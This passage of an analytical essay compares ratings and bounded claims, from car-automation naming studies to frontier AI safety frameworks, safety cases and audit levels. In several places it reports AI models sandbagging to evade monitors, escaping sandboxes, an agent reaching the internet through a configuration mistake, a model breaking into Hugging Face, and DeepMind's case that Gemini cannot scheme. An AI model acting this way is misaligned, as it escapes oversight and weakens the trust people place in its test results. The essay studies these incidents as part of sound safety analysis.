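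The survey measured what people infer from a system's name without being told its limits. It can't show how Tesla owners drive, since they have a manual and hear warnings from the car. A name can evidently lead people to trust a system too little as well as too much. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving with eyes on the road, yet at least two-thirds of drivers surveyed did not think hands-free driving would be safe with it.

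In a second study, IIHS tested whether people noticed a system's limit and whether they understood it. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and used the dashboard to work out what its driver assistance was doing. Half first received a short explanation of the symbols. Most people without this training struggled to tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. Many of those with training noticed, but often couldn't explain why.

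Training did not help much when the car failed to detect a vehicle because it was still too far ahead. Most people in both groups struggled to understand this. The driver needs to be ready to brake, but the display looks the same whether the road is clear or the vehicle ahead is beyond the sensor's range. The pharmacy assistant would have a similar problem if it showed no warning both when it had checked a dose and when it had been unable to.

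The system in that E-Class was called Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz later used the same name for its Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road. A driver who relied on the name alone could get used to looking away in a car with the Level 3 system, then do the same in the E-Class, where it is dangerous.

### Owners who had seen the warnings

People who use a system regularly can still trust it beyond its limits. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Although none of the systems could safely replace the driver, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

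The name can't be the whole explanation, because Super Cruise had a higher figure than Autopilot. Super Cruise's television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the system let owners take their hands off the wheel for long periods. Owners may learn more from years of experience with what a car allows than from any label. But IIHS did not assign the cars at random. Most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, and people who wanted to do other things while driving may have chosen a hands-free car.

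This survey comes closer to testing whether people act on a limit. Many owners had received reminders to watch the road. About 40% of those with Super Cruise or Autopilot also reported that the system had switched itself off and would not restart, which both systems do as a last resort when the driver ignores warnings. Some of these owners had probably mistaken a brief interruption for this lockout, but IIHS still takes the figure as a sign that many drivers did not respond to the reminders.

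Understanding a limit may not be enough to make people keep to it. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* warns that the problem persists even among drivers who know what the system can't do and have decided to stay alert. A pharmacist who has seen the assistant answer 2,000 questions correctly may likewise spend less time checking its work even though she knows she should check it, and a clearer statement of scope would not solve that problem.

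Most owners in the 2022 survey said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer. Once they knew the purpose of a system that locks out inattentive drivers, most also thought it would make them feel safer. People may therefore accept more enforcement of a limit than developers expect, at least when someone explains the reason.

### California's case against Tesla

Tesla stated a limit for Autopilot in its user manual. In 2019, IIHS president David Harkey pointed out that the manual clearly called the system's steering a "hands-on feature", but that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody". California had to decide whether Tesla could advertise the system under a name that suggested otherwise.

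California's motor vehicle department filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. On 16 December 2025, the department announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that it had adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla broke state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing.

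Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling that the name Autopilot followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the California DMV reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the term. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using it in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise the system.

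The case shows that a regulator can treat a product name as a misleading claim even when the manual states the product's limits accurately. It does not show how many people the name misled, or whether drivers became more careful after the name was dropped. A survey of the same owners before and after the change would be much better evidence.

Buyers who bring their own lawsuits can find it hard to prove which of them saw an advertising claim. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ended a class action over claims that Tesla's cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof that all class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. A court may therefore need evidence that people saw a claim before it considers what the claim led them to believe.

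### When one function fails

Bounded claims would be most useful if people could trust one function of a system and distrust another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Experiments with simulated machinery have produced conflicting results on how well people do this.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation, Part II*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that was partly automatic. When one function of an automatic component was faulty, the operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component in the same plant. This is sensible, because two functions of one pump are more likely to share a fault than two unrelated machines are.

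Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that people distinguished much less between aids. Participants steered in a flight simulation while watching several gauges, with automated aids to warn them of problems. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated unreliable ones. They were busy with a second task, which may have left them little attention to track each aid's record.

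In both experiments, people trusted a good function less because of a bad one. Trust may also spread from a good function to a bad one, which is more dangerous, but these results don't establish that it spreads as easily. Users of a language model have fewer clues to tell functions apart than users of either simulation did. The plant had separate machines and the cockpit had separate gauges, but the pharmacy assistant answers questions about tablets and infusions in the same box and the same confident tone.

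Readers can also fail to distinguish between written grades. In IFIC's research, people rated the evidence for an A claim and a C claim very differently when they saw each by itself, but the difference disappeared when both claims appeared on one report card. *Nature of the evidence base and strengths, challenges and recommendations*, a 2023 position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, concludes that in countries with more types of health claim, the claims tend to confuse consumers rather than help them. If an assessor publishes forty separately graded claims about an assistant, many readers will probably remember only a single average.

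### How people generalise from a model's answers

Most users of a language model never read an assessment of it. They try a few questions and use the answers to decide what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations of a model after learning whether it got a question right. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

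People generalised in consistent ways, and the researchers could train a program to predict how. The models did not always fit the pattern people expected. We can reasonably expect a person who answers a hard chemistry question correctly to manage simple arithmetic, but a model that answers the same question may fail at the arithmetic. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

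An invented example shows how this can happen. A pharmacy has 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones. An older assistant gets 2% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones wrong, while a newer assistant gets 1% and 10% wrong. The old one fails so visibly that pharmacists use it only for easy questions, where it makes about 6 errors in 300 answers. The new one impresses them, so they use it for all 400 questions, and it makes about 13 errors. The error rate rises from 2% to 3.25% even though the new assistant is better at both kinds of question.

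GPT-4 is now an old model, and people have had more practice with AI since 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the mechanism applies to any system whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. The pharmacist would not learn about this difference from a rating based on average performance, but she could from a separate error rate for hard questions, if she saw it and used it.

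### Certification labels for AI

Experiments on AI certification have mostly tested whether a label increases trust. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others selected to match the census. A label made participants more willing to trust and use AI, whether the stakes were low or high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but would help less with worries about how well a system performs.

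This is good evidence that people notice a label when a survey shows it to them and that it affects what they say they would do, but weak evidence that labels make trust more accurate, because a label that made people trust every system more, good or bad, would have the same effect in this kind of survey. To test accuracy, researchers would need to show people both good and bad systems, or tasks inside and outside a label's scope, and check whether the label helped them tell the difference.

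In a 2025 experiment, described in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy when it gave its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning attached to one answer may work better than a general label because the reader doesn't have to remember it or decide whether it applies. But such a warning is useful only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right, which it may not be for unfamiliar questions. Participants only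 judged the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a busy pharmacist would check one.

### Shoppers, drivers and professional buyers

Unlike a shopper, a hospital's purchasing team can spend weeks on a decision, ask the assessor what "harmful error" means and write the limits into a contract. It also has more reason to read carefully, because a mistake could have serious consequences for the hospital. The food experiments therefore probably exaggerate how badly such a team would misread a claim.

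Knowledgeable people still make mistakes. In Derby and Levy's experiment, more educated people were more sceptical of health claims, but people who already knew about a nutrient's effects were more easily persuaded by claims about it. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that AI is good at arithmetic might accept a claim about doses too readily. The American defence agency that planned to put Windows NT on a network was also a professional buyer, but its chief information officer didn't know what the agency's own study had concluded.

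The people who buy a system are often not the ones who use it. A purchasing officer compares products carefully before choosing one, but the pharmacist is more like the car owners in the IIHS survey. She uses the assistant every day, is usually right to rely on it and has other work to do. A well-written claim could persuade the buyer to choose the right product, but the pharmacist might never read it.

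None of these experiments gave some professional buyers a rating and others a bounded claim for the same AI system, then recorded which uses they allowed. Until one does, the evidence from shoppers and drivers is a reason not to rely on people reading limits correctly. A hospital that has read the assistant's claim can ask the developer to block questions about children, so that the pharmacist doesn't have to notice, understand or remember the limit.

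## Levels and claims in frontier AI companies' safety decisions

Companies that build frontier AI grade their models mainly to decide which protections a model needs before they train it further, let employees use it or release it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Journalists and customers also read the grades, although none of the three best-known schemes measures how safe a product is:

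| Scheme | What it grades | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards** | The strength of a set of safeguards | A higher level means a safer model |
| **OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds** | A model's ability to do things that could lead to severe harm | The released product is that dangerous |
| **Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs)** | A model's ability in areas that could lead to severe harm | A model below every level is safe |

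### Anthropic's safeguard levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the ASL Standards as technical and operational measures, so an ASL grades safeguards. The company's original policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. An ASL therefore resembles the ASIL of a car's steering, which indicates how much care the steering needs rather than how safe the car is.

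A reader could take a high ASL as good news, because the safeguards are strong, or as bad news, because the model needs them. Suppose model A has a higher ASL than model B. Without safeguards, A would help 1 in 10 attackers and B would help 1 in 1,000. A's safeguards stop 99% of the attackers it would help, and B's weaker safeguards stop half. With safeguards, A helps 1 in 1,000 attackers and B helps 1 in 2,000, so A is more dangerous despite its higher level. If A's safeguards stopped 99.9%, A would be safer than B.

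AI Safety Levels (ASLs) now have a much smaller place in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main sections of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports, while the ASLs appear in an appendix of notes. Version 3 moved the policy from fixed levels towards argued assessments of risk.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it says the effect of Anthropic's new policy depends on how the company carries it out and how other companies react. A fixed level gives a company less room to argue its way to a convenient conclusion, as happened in the Nimrod safety case.

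Outside review is meant to limit that risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. METR had already reviewed two of the company's risk reports.

Suppose a Risk Report rated a new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The rating would cover only one kind of risk, so it would be a narrower claim than "the model is low-risk". A hospital could not use it to predict how often the model would get a dose wrong.

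The report would also need to state the conditions behind any test results. For example, testers might put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it, and find that it used files from outside in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for an earlier model. That would be good evidence of improvement, but the 3% would not measure how often the model would break out of a sandbox in ordinary use.

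The model might also suspect that it was being tested, as a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in the AI Security Institute's tests. A rating of "low" would describe the risk but not this doubt about the evidence, while "low, but with more uncertainty than usual" would cover both.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it could significantly amplify existing routes to such harm, and the Critical level if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

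Each threshold is shorthand for a sentence, like the labels in the cash-machine example. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. The sentence specifies the users and the baseline, but it has no number to define "meaningful". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

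- With tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, and write working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the document, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical on 1 September, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive that grade.

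OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI then assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on these too, and found and used two unknown flaws while working on them. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

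This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected systems, because a few successes are enough to show what a model *can* do. Generalizing from one browser and one operating system to "many" systems takes more judgement, but if OpenAI was wrong about that, it erred on the side of caution.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September. This judgement matters more than the first to anyone deciding whether to use Astra. "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as "acceptably safe" is in a safety case. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations about safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

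If OpenAI made those safeguards ten times as effective, Astra would still be rated Critical, because the grade measures what the model can do. A customer might also think that "Critical" means Astra is badly protected, because security specialists often use the word for a serious software flaw.

A capability grade can also be too low, which leads the company to use weaker safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do.

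Models could cause the same mistake by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could sandbag without detection. This result doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag without such instructions, and OpenAI also found that it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. The 2025 framework's remedy for sandbagging is either to find a test that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

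### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels (CCLs) for three sources of risk: misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model below every CCL could still be dangerous in other ways. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these categories omit harm from simple mistakes and from combinations of the three sources, such as a person misusing a misaligned model.

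Some models may not have had a full test. DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level (CCL). According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests is also below the CCL.

Suppose the CCL corresponds to 80 points on some test and the alert threshold is 60. A model scores 50 in January, and the next round of testing is in July. If scores rise by 4 points a month, a model finished in June would score 70, and the assumption would hold. If they rise by 8 points a month, it would score 90, and "below the CCL" would be false. The verdict therefore depends on both a test result and a forecast of progress.

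### Safety cases at OpenAI

After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September). The paper proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complications. An AI model's safety case therefore may not meet the standards of those industries.

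OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the handling of a model into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them:

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
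| **Internal deployment** | Employees' everyday work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers that block dangerous actions, monitoring |
| **External deployment** | Customers and the public | The model's training, classifiers, investigations afterwards |

A claim can be true at one stage and false at the next. "The model cannot reach the internet" is supposed to hold during research, but once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A safety case from the research stage would therefore need a new argument before employees could use the model.

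The claim did not always hold during research either. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the task ran for about two and a half more hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

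OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. That limit doesn't cover the time between the model starting to misbehave and the order. The version in the Japanese headline, "Stops within 35 seconds", doesn't say when the 35 seconds start. If people had taken two hours to decide what to do on 20 September, a faster switch would have saved very little time. OpenAI has partly dealt with this delay by making tasks stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

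### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Researchers at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case in 2025. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The case covers "internal deployment" and has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to avoid oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness is an understanding of what the model is and what situation it is in.
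2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm in this way, whatever its goals are. This is the argument's main advantage, because nobody can reliably prove what a model's goals are.

The second premise fails only if Gemini has both the stealth and the awareness. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that it has each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the model had sandbagged, both sets of tests could be wrong for the same reason, and the chance could be as high as 5%. A 10% doubt about the first premise, which more tests of stealth and awareness would not reduce, would raise the total doubt to as much as 15%.

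Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case, using Assurance 2.0. They judged the support for each part separately:

| Part of the argument | DeepMind's evidence | The reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm needs top human-level stealth | A comparison with human employees, whose oversight has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company | Not established |
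| Severe harm needs basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus", with two sources | The sources show only that awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees |
| Gemini lacks the stealth | Poor results on test tasks | Moderate support for these tasks, weak support for real use |
| Gemini lacks the awareness | Poor results on test tasks | Moderate support for the behaviours in these tests, weak support for real use |

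The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change got past the company's ordinary oversight.

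These accidents don't show that a saboteur would succeed, but they weaken DeepMind's comparison with human employees. A misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth if it could get approval for one harmful change that looked like an honest mistake.

Whether the examples count also depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which the safety case did not define. Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, so Knight Capital's loss was not severe by their definition. OpenAI's definition starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the British losses from CrowdStrike. Evidence that refutes a claim under one company's definition might therefore be irrelevant under another's.

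Other limits were missing or vague. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. DeepMind expected its argument to hold in the near future, but did not specify what would make it stop holding. Situational awareness also helps make a model useful, so DeepMind would probably be trying to improve one of the abilities that the case relied on Gemini lacking.

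DeepMind did list several defeaters of its own. It did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers' most basic finding was that they could not tell which decision the safety case supported, even after reading it alongside DeepMind's framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company might have used it in deciding to deploy the model, or published it only as exploratory research. A paper that explores how to argue about scheming can reasonably leave gaps, but those gaps would be serious if someone relied on the argument to let a model work on Google's own systems.

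This uncertainty also affects how harshly to judge DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, and said its shortcomings reflect the state of the whole field. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. They also had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing information may exist inside the company. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method they used, so he is well qualified but not a neutral judge of its value.

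The objections about scope don't depend on that method, since anyone can see that "severe harm" needs a definition. The narrower claim that the tests support is still worth having:

> In DeepMind's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the kinds of situational awareness tested.

Independent review on this scale may be too slow for the companies' release schedules. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months on a single round of comments, or about four person-months in total. OpenAI released Astra about a month after it first said it could not rule out Critical capability. Four people working full-time could do the same amount of work in a month, but that would leave no time for the company to reply and the reviewers to check its answers.

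### Whether the limits survive repetition

The reports about Astra show, on a small scale, what happens when others repeat a company's claims. OpenAI wrote that Astra can attack many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That condition also appears in OpenAI's short overview and in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) correctly called Critical a "capability threshold".

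News coverage sometimes dropped the uncertainty in a company's statements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The next day, eWeek ran the headline *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The headline proved right about Astra when OpenAI reached the same conclusion two weeks later, but nobody had established this at the time. Nine days before eWeek's headline, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had kept the uncertainty with the word "potential". The same article listed harmful persuasion as one of the framework's high-risk areas, although it is not among the three that OpenAI tracks in the 2025 version.

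Some coverage also omitted the limits of test results. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber *jailbreak* tests, which use tricks to get a model to break its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* linked the figure to those tests, but ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, gave it as the refusal rate for "harmful requests".

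That wording makes the figure seem to cover requests about poisons or fraud, which these tests did not measure. It also omits that the test requests were deliberately difficult, so Astra may well refuse a larger share of ordinary harmful requests. But an attacker can keep trying. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked, unless another safeguard stopped the attacker first.

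OpenAI attached an explicit warning to another result. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The company wrote that the figures described behaviour without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". The National CIO Review included this qualification as "without production safeguards". Neither account gives the number of runs, so a reader can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on Astra's attack rate. That limit would be about 10% if there were 30 runs and 1% if there were 300.

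The company's overview left out both sets of figures and described Astra as "significantly more robust" and "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't easily check these phrases, although the wording is hard to misquote. The overview still kept some unfavourable findings, including that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour, which makes the model harder to monitor.

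These few reports show that careful wording at the source isn't enough, since ThaiCERT and The National CIO Review repeated the same result and only one kept its scope, but they can't show how often limits disappear. Labels have a further weakness because the part people repeat may never have contained the limit. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short item for Bloomberg Government, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" *risk*. However, OpenAI's High is a grade of capability before accounting for safeguards. Always calling it "High capability" would make that mistake less likely.

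## What outside auditors of frontier AI could certify

An auditor can test one model carefully and report the result accurately, yet still leave readers badly mistaken about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from a correct finding about one part. This is the strongest objection to bounded claims, because stating a claim's limits does not reduce the dangers outside them.

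### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A frontier AI company has many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so even a flawless audit of the company's public products that month would not have covered it.

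*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The system's behaviour also depends on its filters, search tools, memory, and the rules that route each question to a model. If the developer of the pharmacy assistant let it search the web, the results from the 3,000 test queries would be evidence about a different system. The same problem can exist from the start of an audit if the auditor tests a trial configuration that customers never use.

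*Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends 10 mg of a syrup that contains 50 mg per millilitre, but the hospital's ordering system is designed to treat every number it receives as millilitres. The patient gets 10 ml, which is 50 times the right dose, although both products passed their own tests. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may be low-risk behind strong controls.

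*Boundary mismatch* means measuring security in the wrong place. A company may protect its public product with secure logins and abuse monitoring but store its *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, much less carefully. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

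Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is good advice about what to examine, but it doesn't follow that auditors should give the company a rating. A rating of the whole company is still based only on the parts that somebody examined, and it doesn't show which parts those were.

A bounded claim can address the problem more directly if it is about coverage:

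> This list includes every model that the company trained in 2026 using more than the agreed amount of computing power.

If a company lists 40 models and the auditor tested three, anyone can see that the other 37 were not tested. But the auditor can confirm the list only with detailed records of how the company used its chips, and few outsiders have ever seen such records.

### AI Assurance Levels

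How much an auditor can confirm depends mostly on access, time and money. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates, from January 2026, assume that companies and funders invest in the necessary methods:

| Level | Main access | Duration | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
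| **AAL-2: moderate** | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; interviews across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3: high** | Everything about all models; training data; internal decisions as they happen | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4: very high** | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

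They also give a sample conclusion for each level. In slightly simpler words, these are:

- **AAL-1:** In three weeks of testing through the system's programming interface, we found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.
- **AAL-2:** We repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this product.
- **AAL-3:** We can continuously see all major training runs and products, and computing records confirm that there were no undisclosed runs above the agreed size.
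- **AAL-4:** Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

All four conclusions are bounded claims, so the proposal allows levels and claims to be used together. Each level comes with a conclusion whose limits readers can check. But the conclusions are about different things, so the AAL-4 example isn't a stronger version of the AAL-1 example. At AAL-2, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its release procedure even if the procedure was useless.

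The levels differ in which mistakes and lies an auditor could catch. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They could find an obvious fault but would miss abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and they would learn little about the company's other systems. At AAL-2, they check that the model they tested is the one customers use, which rules out one kind of configuration drift. They could also catch a company that reported only its best test results, but probably not a sophisticated fraud.

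An AAL-3 audit could deal with much of the portfolio problem, because the auditors would account for the company's computing power and could examine any system they chose. They would still assume that nobody had tampered with their monitoring. An AAL-4 audit would not rely on that assumption. Several independent teams would inspect buildings, test samples of hardware to destruction and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for AAL-4 such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

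For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level can rule out deliberate deception. An honest report at either level could support useful claims about particular systems and procedures, but its evidence would fall far short of showing that the company is safe.

### Good audits with bad findings

An AAL grades the audit, not the company, so a high level can mean that a bad finding is more reliable. If an AAL-3 audit found that a thief could copy one company's models within a day, and a three-week AAL-1 audit found no serious problems at another, a buyer who ranked companies by level would put the first company higher.

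The way audits work could make this mistake more common. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable examples because, in practice, auditors and companies work together, and the company may fix problems before anyone publishes the results. This is good for safety, but if 19 out of 20 published AAL-3 reports are favourable, readers will learn to treat "AAL-3" as a mark of safety. That assumption will usually be right, but it will lead them to misjudge the company with the unfavourable report.

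Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would keep the distinction, but the precedents are discouraging. Buyers took EAL4 as a grade for the security of Windows, and American shoppers had more confidence in a health claim marked "B" than in the same claim with no grade. The name won't help either. According to a footnote in the proposal, somebody else had already used "AI Assurance Level" to mean something very different. AAL also stands for a scale of login security, and it differs by one letter from Anthropic's ASL, which grades safeguards.

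Putting the finding before the assurance level might reduce the confusion. "Safeguards inadequate (AAL-3)" is hard to mistake for praise, but a company with that result could truthfully advertise that it had "completed an AAL-3 audit".

### Ten claims at 95%

A report on a whole company would contain many findings, and someone will want to know what they add up to. Suppose there are ten claims and the auditor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is:

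> 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The doubts may not be independent, but the chance that at least one claim is false can't be greater than the ten doubts added together. So in any case:

> Chance that all ten are true ≥ 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 50% if no two can be false at the same time, and 95% if they all depend on one doubtful assumption and are true or false together. For example, if the only doubt is whether a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, being wrong about that would invalidate the whole report.

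To be at least 95% sure that all ten claims are true, however the doubts about them are related, the auditor would need to be 99.5% sure of each. For each error limit like the one in the pharmacy claim, raising the statistical confidence from 95% to 99.5% would take about 5,300 queries without a harmful error instead of 3,000.

Not every reader needs all ten claims. A hospital that uses the assistant only for adult oral doses can rely on the one claim about those doses, with 95% confidence. If the auditor replaced the ten claims with a single grade meaning "all ten are true", the hospital would have only 60% confidence in the grade and could no longer tell that the claim it needed was better supported.

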